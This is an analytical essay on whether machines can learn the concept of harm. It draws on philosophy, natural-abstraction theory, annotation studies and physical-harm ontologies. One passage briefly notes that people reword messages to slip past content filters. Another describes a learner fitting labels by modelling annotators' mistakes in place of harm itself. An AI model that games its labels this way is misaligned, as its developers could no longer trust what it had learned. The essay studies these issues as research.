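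This explains Schiavo's case well, but the concept of a cat has uncertain boundaries too. Whether a bronze cat counts depends on whether the task is to catalogue sculpture or count strays. People rarely care much about the answer, though, and a developer who gets it wrong can easily fix it. With harm, the unfamiliar cases are often the ones where a mistake is most serious.

Most harm is familiar, though. Breaking someone's knees harmed them in ancient Greece for the same reasons as today, so old examples would be good training data for recognizing new ones. Yudkowsky's premise limits how far a learned concept can extend to unfamiliar cases. The ordinary cases may still follow a pattern a machine could find, though some philosophers have doubted this.

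### Whether harmful acts have a shape

Two acts cannot differ in cruelty without differing in some other way, such as what the victim felt or what the attacker intended. Philosophers describe this by saying that the evaluative supervenes on the descriptive. This seems encouraging for machine learning because it means the descriptive facts about a case determine the right label.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no pattern to learn. In a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, he writes that however long a list one makes of the things an evaluative word applies to, there may be no way, in descriptive terms, "of grouping just such items together". Someone who knew the list but didn't understand the word would then be unable to apply it to new cases. The philosopher Simon Blackburn called such concepts shapeless, which gave the idea its name.

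If harm is shapeless in this sense, a learner with no grasp of what is good or bad for people could memorise its training labels but would have no pattern to generalise from. Shapelessness would then be a strong enough premise to distinguish the concept of harm from the concept of a cat.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a chapter first published in 2000. They begin by observing that descriptive facts change people's verdicts. Someone who hears that an act broke a promise may think it wrong, then think it right on learning that it saved a life. They might think it wrong again on learning that it caused many other deaths. Tsu (2012) sets out the rest of their argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* and then criticises it.

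People have finite minds and learn a word from a finite number of examples, yet they can apply it to new cases, and other speakers mostly agree with them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common that people have learned to recognize, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. The common property may be that each case has at least one of several features. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith hold that games still share a property of this kind.

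They add that words apply to things because of what the things are like, so people who condemn contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to glasses, which are also unnatural. If wrong acts shared no pattern apart from being wrong, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" to them so consistently.

Tsu offers several other explanations of how people manage to use concepts such as harm. Jay Garfield argues that the description of any shared feature must be short and clear enough for people to learn, but nobody has been able to produce one even for games. Research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggests that people learn the features of typical examples, such as flight in birds, which is why they take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. According to John Horty, a competent speaker knows rules that hold by default and when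 to set them aside.

These objections are serious for a theory of human concepts but much weaker against machine learning, because a neural network's rule does not have to be short or clear. The cat classifier tracks a pattern that is spread over millions of weights and that nobody can put into words. Prototypes and defaults are also patterns, despite their exceptions, and a network could learn either even if no single feature is common to all the cases.

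McDowell's own explanation is harder to dismiss. He holds that people agree on new cases because they share a "form of life", a common sense of what matters, what is funny and what counts as a rebuke. Tsu describes an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as pious.

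A machine in the foreigner's position would do badly with only recordings of the dance. It would do better if it also had a record of how the onlookers responded and what else they admire, because people's reactions to acts may share a pattern even if the acts themselves don't. McDowell's argument therefore applies much more strongly to a learner that sees only labeled descriptions of acts, which puts it in the cat classifier's position, than to one with extensive evidence about the people who use the word.

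Jackson and his co-authors show at most that a learner with human inductive biases can pick up an evaluative concept from examples. People are born with social instincts, feel pain and grow up among others who feel it too, and this may help them pick out the right pattern from a handful of cases. A machine with a different starting point could learn a different pattern from the same examples.

The influence of context doesn't settle the dispute either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* gives the example of a funny remark. Its being funny is often a reason to make it, but can be a reason against making it, and may be no reason at all if the remark would also offend. Features of harmful acts vary in a similar way, as with the surgeon's cut. Defenders of moral principles answer that this variation can itself follow rules. They also point out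 that grammar has rules, yet a person can simply "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, and few speakers could state the rule it breaks.

Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen defended is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, which he points out leaves open that they aren't. He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to evaluative concepts. States of pain may have no physical feature in common across all creatures that feel it, and many other ordinary words can't be defined in terms that don't already presuppose them.

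If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness cannot make the concept of harm harder to learn than the concept of a cat. Nobody has defined "cat" in terms of coloured points either. The philosophical dispute doesn't rule out that machines will fail to find the pattern in harmful acts, but it gives little reason to think they must.

### Natural abstractions

A more optimistic idea is that the world leads very different learners to the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) observes that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. The details that do can often be summarised briefly, and he suggests that everyday concepts are summaries of this kind.

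Trees are the main example in Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020). The exact position of every molecule in a tree has no detectable effect on an observer across a field, because the movement of the air masks it, but the tree's height and species do. A concept of trees therefore helps a learner with limited memory predict the world. Wentworth points out that neural networks of several designs have developed such a concept without anyone specifying it, sometimes in the activity of a single artificial neuron.

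Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable Λ translates into Bob's terms, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers. She can have that guarantee if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

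P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that once Λ is known, one set of observations gives no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, means that either set alone is enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both, at least approximately. Measurements in either half of the container give the temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules on the left by studying those on the right.

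The conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable must also account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ, so Bob's variable must contain Λ. They are also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanation, and Alice's variable translates into both only if each of them determines it.

A broken leg meets the conditions fairly well. A doctor can infer the fracture from either an X-ray or the patient's limp, and once the doctor knows about the fracture, the limp adds little to a prediction of what the X-ray will show. Two very different learners should therefore both end up with something like the concept of a fracture. But the X-ray and the limp don't determine whether the fracture is a harm overall. They may look the same whether a surgeon broke the bone to reset it or an attacker broke it, so they don't determine whether the patient is better or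 worse off, let alone which comparison should count.

Wentworth and Lorell state that these variables, which they call natural latents, don't always exist. Their theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable contains Alice's, not that anyone can easily find it there. For example, a complete simulation of a forest's molecules contains every tree, but no list of which molecules belong to which tree.

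*Alignment By Default* considers whether human values could be a natural abstraction as well. Wentworth argued in 2020 that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good model of people would include those values. His personal estimate was a chance of about 70% that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, and he attributed much of the remaining 30% to his uncertainty about the theory. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the research programme, separates the general claim that many learners form similar abstractions from Wentworth's particular mathematical account of them, and criticises both the programme's progress and its relevance to making AI safe.

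A learner may not find the pattern that harmful acts share, because learners will converge on a concept only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree plausibly does, but justice also depends on human instincts and the histories of particular societies, which another kind of learner may not share. Harm seems to lie between the two. Injury, illness and death are as much a part of the physical world as trees, but whether a missing tip harms a waiter depends on a default level of well-being set by local custom.

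Even partial convergence would weaken the argument from arithmetic. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies can learn a new word from a few examples, which is possible only if they have mostly worked out the candidate meanings before they hear it. A learner that already has about a thousand candidate concepts could in principle identify the right one from ten labels, provided that each label rules out half of the remaining candidates. A pretrained language model similarly has candidate concepts before it receives its first example labelled "harmful".

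### Redrawing a concept for new cases

Concepts also change when the world does. Before there were aeroplanes, landowners had little reason to ask whether they owned the air above their fields. Once people began to fly, old examples of trespass couldn't settle the question, because none of them involved height. The law now generally lets aircraft cross private land without the owner's permission, probably because a plane flying high enough does the owner no damage, and needing consent from every landowner on the route would make flying impractical.

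On this view, concepts are partly tools for getting what people value, and when a new dimension appears, people redraw a concept by asking which version would serve them best. Machines can, to some extent, learn to group things by value. DeepMind's game-playing program of 2015 received only the picture on the screen and the score. When it played Space Invaders, it learned similar representations for some screens that looked quite different, because they were likely to lead to similar numbers of future points.

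The program had a score to learn from, however, and nobody can supply one for harm without already having answers about what is harmful. A learner can test descriptive concepts through its predictions. If it misunderstands how fractures heal, its predictions will fail and it can correct itself. But if it extends "harm" to a new technology in a way that people would reject, it may still predict every physical consequence correctly. It could stop using the concept and those predictions would be just as accurate, as a physicist can describe a factory without mentioning money.

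To extend the concept of harm as people do, a machine would need to notice when a case is unlike anything in its training, and find out which features of the case matter before judging it. The second step is easy to get wrong, because a description can be true in every detail and still leave out the one fact that makes a case harmful. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by producing a plucked chicken. Someone who was told only that Diogenes had brought a featherless biped would have had no reason to object to calling it a man.

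Nobody has shown that machines need a special mechanism to find the pattern that harmful acts share. They may learn to find it from enough examples of people dealing with unfamiliar cases. But the existing labels cannot confirm that they have succeeded, because the test consists of cases those labels don't cover.

### Proxies for harm

A learner could use many features as proxies for harm. A classifier trained on messages labelled harmful or harmless could do well by looking for words such as "kill" and "bomb", which are more common in threats than in harmless messages. It would then flag a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process and miss a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Dialect could also become a proxy. If annotators marked messages in one dialect as offensive more often than messages in others, a classifier could reduce its training error by detecting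 the dialect.

A test set from the same source would not expose either mistake. Developers would have to change one feature at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did with photographs. They could rewrite a threat without its alarming words, or put a harmless message into another dialect, and see whether the verdict changes. People trying to get past a filter run a crude version of this test when they reword a message until it goes through. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, lists such evasion of content moderation among the failures that result from gaps in a specification of harm.

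*Alignment By Default* emphasises that the labels are a proxy for harm. They record what a particular group of people marked as harmful, including the effects of anything those people misread or missed. A learner could fit the labels by using a concept of harm or by modelling the people and their mistakes. Modelling the people fits better whenever the two methods give different answers, so training favours that method if the learner is capable and has enough data.

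Wentworth saw one way a learner could still find the right concept. If the learner already has a simple representation of what people value, and the labels are accurate enough to point to it but too noisy to reveal exactly how the annotators went wrong, then using that representation may be the easiest way to get a good score. He warned that there may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions, and put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20%, assuming the learner has the representation.

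### A claimed proof that harm cannot be learned

Young's preprint claims to settle the matter with information theory. Imagine drawing a case at random and asking whether it is harmful. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the true answer O is beforehand. It is 1 bit if half of all cases are harmful, and 0 if all of them are. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows I, the information encoded in the system. Young's theorem holds that if harm is defined externally to the system, then

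I(O; I) < H(O)

so that some uncertainty about harm always remains, whether the system's information comes from rules, from labels or from demonstrations of good behaviour.

The proof has two steps. Since O is external to the system, it contains information that the system lacks. Perfect knowledge would mean that the system lacks nothing, which contradicts the first step. But the first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. External information can be copied. The result of a coin toss is external to a notebook, but once someone writes it down, the notebook contains the full 1 bit. If "external" instead means "never fully copied", the theorem is true by definition, and Young would still have to show that harm is external in that sense. Nothing in the proof is specific to harm, so it would equally rule out perfect knowledge of cats.

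The claim about demonstrations has a further problem. Young defines the semantic entropy of a concept by the spread of meanings that people give it:

H(S) = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

where P(m) is the share of people, or the weight, behind the meaning m. If everyone means the same thing, it is 0. If people divide equally between two meanings, it is 1 bit. Young then asserts that even with infinitely many demonstrations, the information a system gains about harm "remains bounded by the semantic entropy" of human values. Taken literally, this means that a system could learn nothing at all about a perfectly clear concept, for which the bound would be zero, and more about a vaguer one. That is the reverse of what Young's argument needs.

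Young also proposes to test the theory by measuring H(O) from people's disagreement over 1,000 medical scenarios, but disagreement is a different quantity from H(O). If everyone agreed about every scenario and half of the scenarios were harmful, H(O) would still be 1 bit. The inequality Young proposes to test, I(O; I) ≤ H(O), holds for any two variables, so no experiment could refute it.

Young acknowledges that the proof rests on assumptions that others could challenge, and that sorting everything into harmful and harmless leaves out degrees of harm. The suggestion that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones does not depend on the theorem and is worth testing. The observation that people attach different meanings to "harm" is also worth testing. Young illustrates it with a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries.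 An annotator who wants the least total harm will choose the five, while one who wants to spare anyone the worst harm will choose the one. More labels from both would show how often they differ, but not which of them a machine should follow.

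## What people's labels of harm measure

A label of harm is an annotator's answer to a question, and developers can ask different questions. They can ask whether a message contains a threat, whether it breaks a rule against threats, or how harmful it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The wording of the question can change how people label harm, though it hardly matters when they label cats. The choice of annotators can also change the labels of harm.

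In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) propose judging labels as scientists judge measurements. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Annotation teams judge labels mainly by whether annotators agree, which is at best evidence of reliability. Annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong label, as ImageNet's annotators did when they accepted pictures of artefacts as pictures of ancient people.

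### Facts and violations

Suppose a block of flats bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A developer who wants to automate the ban could ask annotators which of these features each dog has, then have a program apply the rule. Those labels would be descriptive, because they report the dog's features. The developer could instead collect normative labels by showing annotators the rule and asking which dogs break it. The two methods should produce the same verdicts, since a dog breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of the features.

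*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules. The last column of the table shows how much higher the average violation rate was with descriptive labels.

| Setting | Any of these breaks the rule | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 |
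| Meal (school) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
| Pet (block of flats) | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 |
| Comment (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 workers on Mechanical Turk labelled each item in each condition. Nobody took part in both conditions for the same setting. In the descriptive condition, people answered three yes-or-no questions about the item's features and never saw the rule. The researchers counted a yes to any question as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

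Combining three answers could explain part of the gap, because a single careless "yes" is enough to produce a violation. But people in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so this can't explain all of it.

The researchers then compared the two sets of 20 verdicts for each item. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Such a test can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the figure for comments is no evidence that any particular comment received a different verdict. The effect on comments shows up only in the average over all 2,000. This makes the study weaker evidence about harm, because threats and insults are much closer to harm than fried food is. Significant differences were more common among contentious items, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest,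 and reached 63% among contentious meals.

People in the normative condition also knew what their judgement was for, which may have affected their answers, since an outfit that shows too much skin for an office may be unremarkable at a party. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the descriptive questions with some context, such as that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the normative ones on average, and on up to half of the individual contentious items. For meals and pets, the context did not significantly change the descriptive answers. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%when context was added.

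Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when they had to declare a violation. Describing a dog wrongly is a harmless mistake, but a wrong verdict could harm its owner. Suppose an annotator thinks that a dog counts as large with probability p. If F is the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real violation, the annotator should declare a violation only when

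p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. An annotator who is 60% sure would then call the dog large but let it stay. The study did not measure how bad annotators considered each mistake, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on normative labels for new items. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from mislabeling 20 to 40% of the training data or discarding 50 to 95% of it. For comments, switching from a small language model to a larger one improved accuracy by 2.12%, while keeping the small model and switching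 from descriptive to normative labels improved it by 5.54%. However, results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

These comparisons treat the normative verdicts as correct. A strict landlord might object that the rule bans large dogs, the dog is large, and the lenient annotators were wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether people should settle the facts first or reach a verdict first, and point out that juries don't usually report their factual findings before their verdict. Still, a developer who wants a system to apply a rule as people do has good reason to collect people's verdicts directly.

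### Rating requests for harm

None of the four rules mentions harm. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators about harm directly and gave them no rule.

The researchers began with 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from harmless (level 0.0) to plainly harmful (level 1.0). In a series about guns, the mildest version asks how to buy one legally, a middle version asks whether private sales are really untraceable, and the last asks for a guide to smuggling. This produced 62,612 prompts. Two other models tagged them with the harmful actions they might involve, the effects these could have, and the values at stake. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which keeps recombining the best selections found so far, to choose 150 prompts that covered many kinds of harm. They wanted borderline cases,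 so they aimed for 64% of the 150 to be at levels 0.4 to 0.6.

A hundred people in the United States rated every prompt from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a question about how to traffic children marked the top. Ratings rose with the intended level, with a rank correlation of 0.59, and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A nurse might ask this as easily as someone in danger. Of six clear-cut requests included as a check, the three harmful ones averaged 92 and the three harmless ones averaged 7. Disagreement in this dataset is therefore much greater than in a random sample of requests.

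Li and colleagues used regression to test what predicted the ratings. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation. The annotators' traits, such as age, politics and moral values, explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the regression included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. A much richer description of the prompts, drawn from a language model's internal representations, still explained only 39.1%. The rest includes random variation and personal differences that the questionnaires missed.

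Prompts tagged for child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings. Psychological harm went with lower ratings when the other features stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to psychological or abstract ones.

A regression can give psychological harm a negative coefficient even when people rated psychologically harmful requests as more harmful, on average, than other requests. Suppose every rating starts at 20, goes up by 60 if the request involves physical danger, and goes down by 10 if it involves psychological harm. Of 100 requests, 40 involve both, 40 involve neither, 10 involve only physical danger and 10 only psychological harm. The requests that involve psychological harm then average 58 and the others 32, because 40 of the first 50 also involve physical danger, compared with 10 of the other 50.

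The tags also came from a model, and the annotators were reading requests to a machine, which often don't mention the person who might suffer emotionally. The result is therefore better evidence of how people rate requests than of how much they think emotional harm matters.

### Predicting one person's ratings

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict the ratings of 50 held-out prompts. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, with the rating scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

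| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier | 0.364 |
| General models fitted to average ratings | about 0.25 |
| General models fitted to one person's ratings | about 0.20 |

The general models included GPT-5 and several versions of Claude. The researchers fitted them by putting the other 100 prompts and their ratings into each model's instructions, without further training.

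WildGuard did even worse than the comparison with random guessing suggests. If a guess is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, its average distance from a rating r is ¼ + (r − ½)². Random guessing had an average error of 0.386, so (r − ½)² averages 0.136, and the average distance between the ratings and the middle of the scale is at most √0.136, or about 0.37. Answering 50, the midpoint of the original scale, every time without reading the prompts would therefore have worked about as well as using WildGuard. In fairness, WildGuard's makers trained it to sort requests into harmful and harmless, and the researchers used its confidence in that verdict as if it were a rating of severity.

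Fitting a model to one person's ratings reduced the error by about a fifth compared with fitting it to the average. Random slips can't be predicted, so people must differ from the average in ways that carry over from one prompt to the next. But some of those differences may have little to do with values. If someone rates everything 15 points higher than other people, a model can learn that habit from 100 ratings without learning anything about what the person considers harmful.

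### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets record far less about each annotator. Developers typically collect a few labels per item and keep the one that most annotators chose.

Suppose a fifth of the available annotators belong to a religious minority. A dataset contains 100 jokes about that minority, which all of its members find harmful and nobody else does. Five annotators, drawn at random, label each joke. The chance that at least three of the five belong to the minority is

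10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Suppose five annotators label each of 100 jokes, each annotator independently has a 20% chance of labeling a joke "harmful", and the majority label is kept. About 67 of the jokes would receive at least one "harmful" label (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), but only about six would keep it after the vote. A classifier trained on the result would probably learn that such jokes are harmless. Its test score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same kind of vote. Adding annotators would remove even more of the "harmful" labels. With three per joke, about ten jokes would keep the label, and with 101 almost none would.

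In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated the same 80/20 split with 150 annotators, 500 items and five labels per item. Majority voting and four more elaborate ways of finding a single correct label recovered the larger group's view well, but lost more of the smaller group's view as the groups disagreed on more items. The NUTMEG method uses each annotator's group membership to estimate a separate answer for each group. It recovered the smaller group's view far better than the other methods, with little or no loss of accuracy on the larger group's view. However, everyone in a simulated group held the same opinion. Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that real people's labels don't follow so neatly from their group.

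*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the time on unanimous posts and 58% on contested ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a different third annotator could easily have flipped a two-to-one vote. But the classifier was also overconfident. Its confidence averaged 71% when it misclassified posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

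Muhumuza and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label, such as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive, did not significantly improve accuracy on contested posts. Modelling 106 annotators separately and averaging the predictions reduced the misplaced confidence to about 50%, but accuracy on contested posts fell to 54.5%. Averaging may have undone some of the benefit because it again gives the majority view the most weight.

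### Noise or a difference in values

If one of five annotators labels a joke "harmful", it could be that a fifth of annotators find the joke harmful, or that everyone finds it harmless but a fifth of all labels are mistakes. Both would typically produce this result, so the votes on one joke can't distinguish them. Asking the same people again helps, because they should usually repeat a considered opinion but not a mistake.

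In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie and colleagues measured how consistently people label posts as offensive, using 50 posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Sixteen people labelled each post as offensive or not, and did so again two weeks later. Two different people agreed 68.3% of the time, and the same person gave the same answer both times only 74.4% of the time.

This is the best evidence for treating disagreement as noise. Let q be the probability that a given person calls a given post offensive on any one occasion. If the two occasions are independent, then

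disagreement between people = disagreement with oneself + 2 · Var(q)

where Var(q) measures how much q varies from person to person. Here 31.7 = 25.6 + 6.1, so about four fifths of the disagreement between people is no greater than people's disagreement with themselves. The remaining 6.1 points still matter. They correspond to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in how readily different people call a post offensive. The sample was small, and people who waver over a borderline post may be reading it with perfect care.

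Some apparent disagreement also disappears when annotators review their answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments labeled for several variables, annotators gave identical answers between 34% and 82% of the time, depending on the variable. After they corrected mistakes and marked where another annotator's different answer was equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every variable. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

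Carelessness can't easily explain some disagreements between annotators, which suggests that their judgments really differ. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of annotators who had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and in 58.2% of these pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. They had evidently read the post and noticed the same things, but disagreed about whether those things amounted to hate speech. The researchers admit that three labels per post are too few to rule out noise.

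Groups of raters can also differ systematically. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a study in which men rated the same AI responses as less toxic than women did. Collecting more labels doesn't always produce a consensus. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

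Dissenters may simply know more, as well. If the question is whether a joke hurts members of a minority, its members are the best witnesses, and a majority that outvotes them may have its facts wrong. That would be neither noise nor a difference in values. Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of problems with labels, which call for different remedies:

| Source | How it could arise with harm | Remedy |
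|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired annotator marks every message containing "kill" as harmful | Retrain or replace the annotator |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't explain whether offence counts as harm | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | A message is a threat or a joke, depending on an earlier message that is missing | Supply the missing message or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Annotators disagree about how much a joke may hurt | Write down which standard to apply |
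| Identity | An AI model answers a question meant for people | Find the right annotators |

Managers who treat every disagreement between annotators as an error can hurt the annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers rejected and declined to pay for large amounts of work because annotators disagreed, although disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the tasks were unclear or impossible.

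The ratings that developers use in post-training mix several of these sources. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases in which people disagreed about which of two AI answers was better. They disagreed over length, layout and personal taste, and over whether the model should have refused for safety reasons, so a preference for one answer may have nothing to do with harm.

### Choosing the question and the annotators

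Clear instructions can remove much of the disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition.

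Pairs of people in the first group agreed 73.9% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Fleiss' kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance. Chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement here, so kappa was only 0.20. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78. The short definition didn't help at all, with a kappa of 0.15.

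Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive, because it records what people believe, and the second prescriptive, because it tells them which standard to apply. Balagopalan and colleagues would call both approaches descriptive, because both groups judged what a post was like, not whether it broke a platform's rules.

A developer who doesn't want to impose one standard can choose openly whose standards count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The user picks a jury, for example one with more members of the groups that online abuse most often targets, and the system combines the jurors' predicted ratings. Juries chosen by 18 moderators of online communities changed 14% of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for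 a standard model. A majority vote also relies on a jury, made up of whoever happened to sign up for the labelling work.

Some of the problems with labels of harm therefore come from how developers gather them, and developers can reduce these problems without abandoning labelling. A system that will judge whether messages break a rule should learn from people who answered that question, and written guidelines can make their answers much more consistent. But developers still have to decide which standard the guidelines should contain. In Young's hospital example, guidelines that favoured the five patients would bring nearly all annotators into agreement, but so would guidelines that favoured the one.

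## Physical harm and knowledge of the physical world

An annotator who labels an act usually knows or can imagine what it led to, but a robot in a kitchen has to judge the act beforehand, so it must predict what the act will do to the people nearby. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, introduced in a 1942 story, begins "A robot may not injure a human being". Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, points out that a machine can't follow even this clause without knowing what a human being is, how people get injured and what can injure them.

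### A pill in a child's mouth

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report from an American hospital about a three-year-old who "had a pill in his mouth from grandmother's pill case" and was diagnosed with poisoning.

Most adults see the danger at once, although the report mentions nothing that is harmful in itself. Millions of people put pills from pill cases in their mouths every day. The judgement that this boy is in danger rests on facts that the report leaves out:

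1. The case holds medicine. A tin of mints can look much the same.
2. Medicine acts on the whole body once someone swallows it, and too much of it can kill.
3. The pill contains an adult's dose. If the grandmother weighs 70 kilograms and the boy 14, he gets five times as much of the drug per kilogram.
4. Older people often take drugs that lower blood pressure or blood sugar, and a healthy child has no need to lower either.
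5. A three-year-old can't read a label and may take a coloured pill for a sweet.
6. He will probably swallow it within seconds, and getting it back after that is difficult.
7. He may look perfectly well for some time afterwards, so his appearance doesn't show that he is safe.
8. A pill case holds many pills, and he may already have eaten others.
9. No doctor prescribed this pill for him.
10. His grandmother is probably nearby. She can take the pill out of his mouth, and she may know what it is.

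The list draws on knowledge of materials, what bodies can withstand, who is present and what usually happens next. Changing a single fact can reverse the judgment. The boy is fine if the pill is a mint, and he may need it if it is his own medicine, but a photograph of him could look identical in both of these cases and in the harmful one. Annotators who mark the case "harmful" may never state these facts, and the label does not record them.

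Jindal and colleagues also suggest that the machine could point at the boy and tell his grandmother what is in his mouth. Whether this removes the danger or only reduces it depends on more facts, such as how well she hears, how quickly she can cross the room and how the three-year-old might react if startled with something in his mouth.

### Taking a verb apart

Recording such facts one accident at a time would never end. In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose a more systematic way to find them. Analysts start with verbs that express thick concepts, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", and identify the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a machine would have to track for each one. Language models can assist, but human analysts direct the work. They produce explicit lists that developers can inspect. Developers could then combine the lists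 into a harm ontology, a structured catalogue of the kinds of harm and what each involves.

For "puncture", an analysis of this kind might look like this:

| What to track | In general | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Something that pierces and something that it pierces | A skewer and a child's arm |
| Properties | A narrow tip, stiffer than the surface it meets; a surface that keeps something in or out | Steel; skin |
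| Mechanism | The pressure at the tip exceeds what the surface can withstand | The skewer goes through the skin |
| Conditions | The tip points at the target, the two are moving together and nothing is in between | A robot turns round, skewer in hand, as a child runs past |
| Damage | The contents get out, or something else gets in | Bleeding, infection, injury to whatever lies beneath |

The mechanism is simple physics. Pressure is force divided by area:

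p = F / A

A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals when a fingertip spreads it over a square centimetre. The same push produces 100 megapascals at the point of a skewer, where the area is a tenth of a square millimetre.

A machine that tracks these features could recognise dangers missing from its labelled examples. Even if those examples included only knives and skewers, it could still infer that a snapped chair leg or a broken aerial might pierce skin. A classifier that has learned only what knives look like would be less able to do this.

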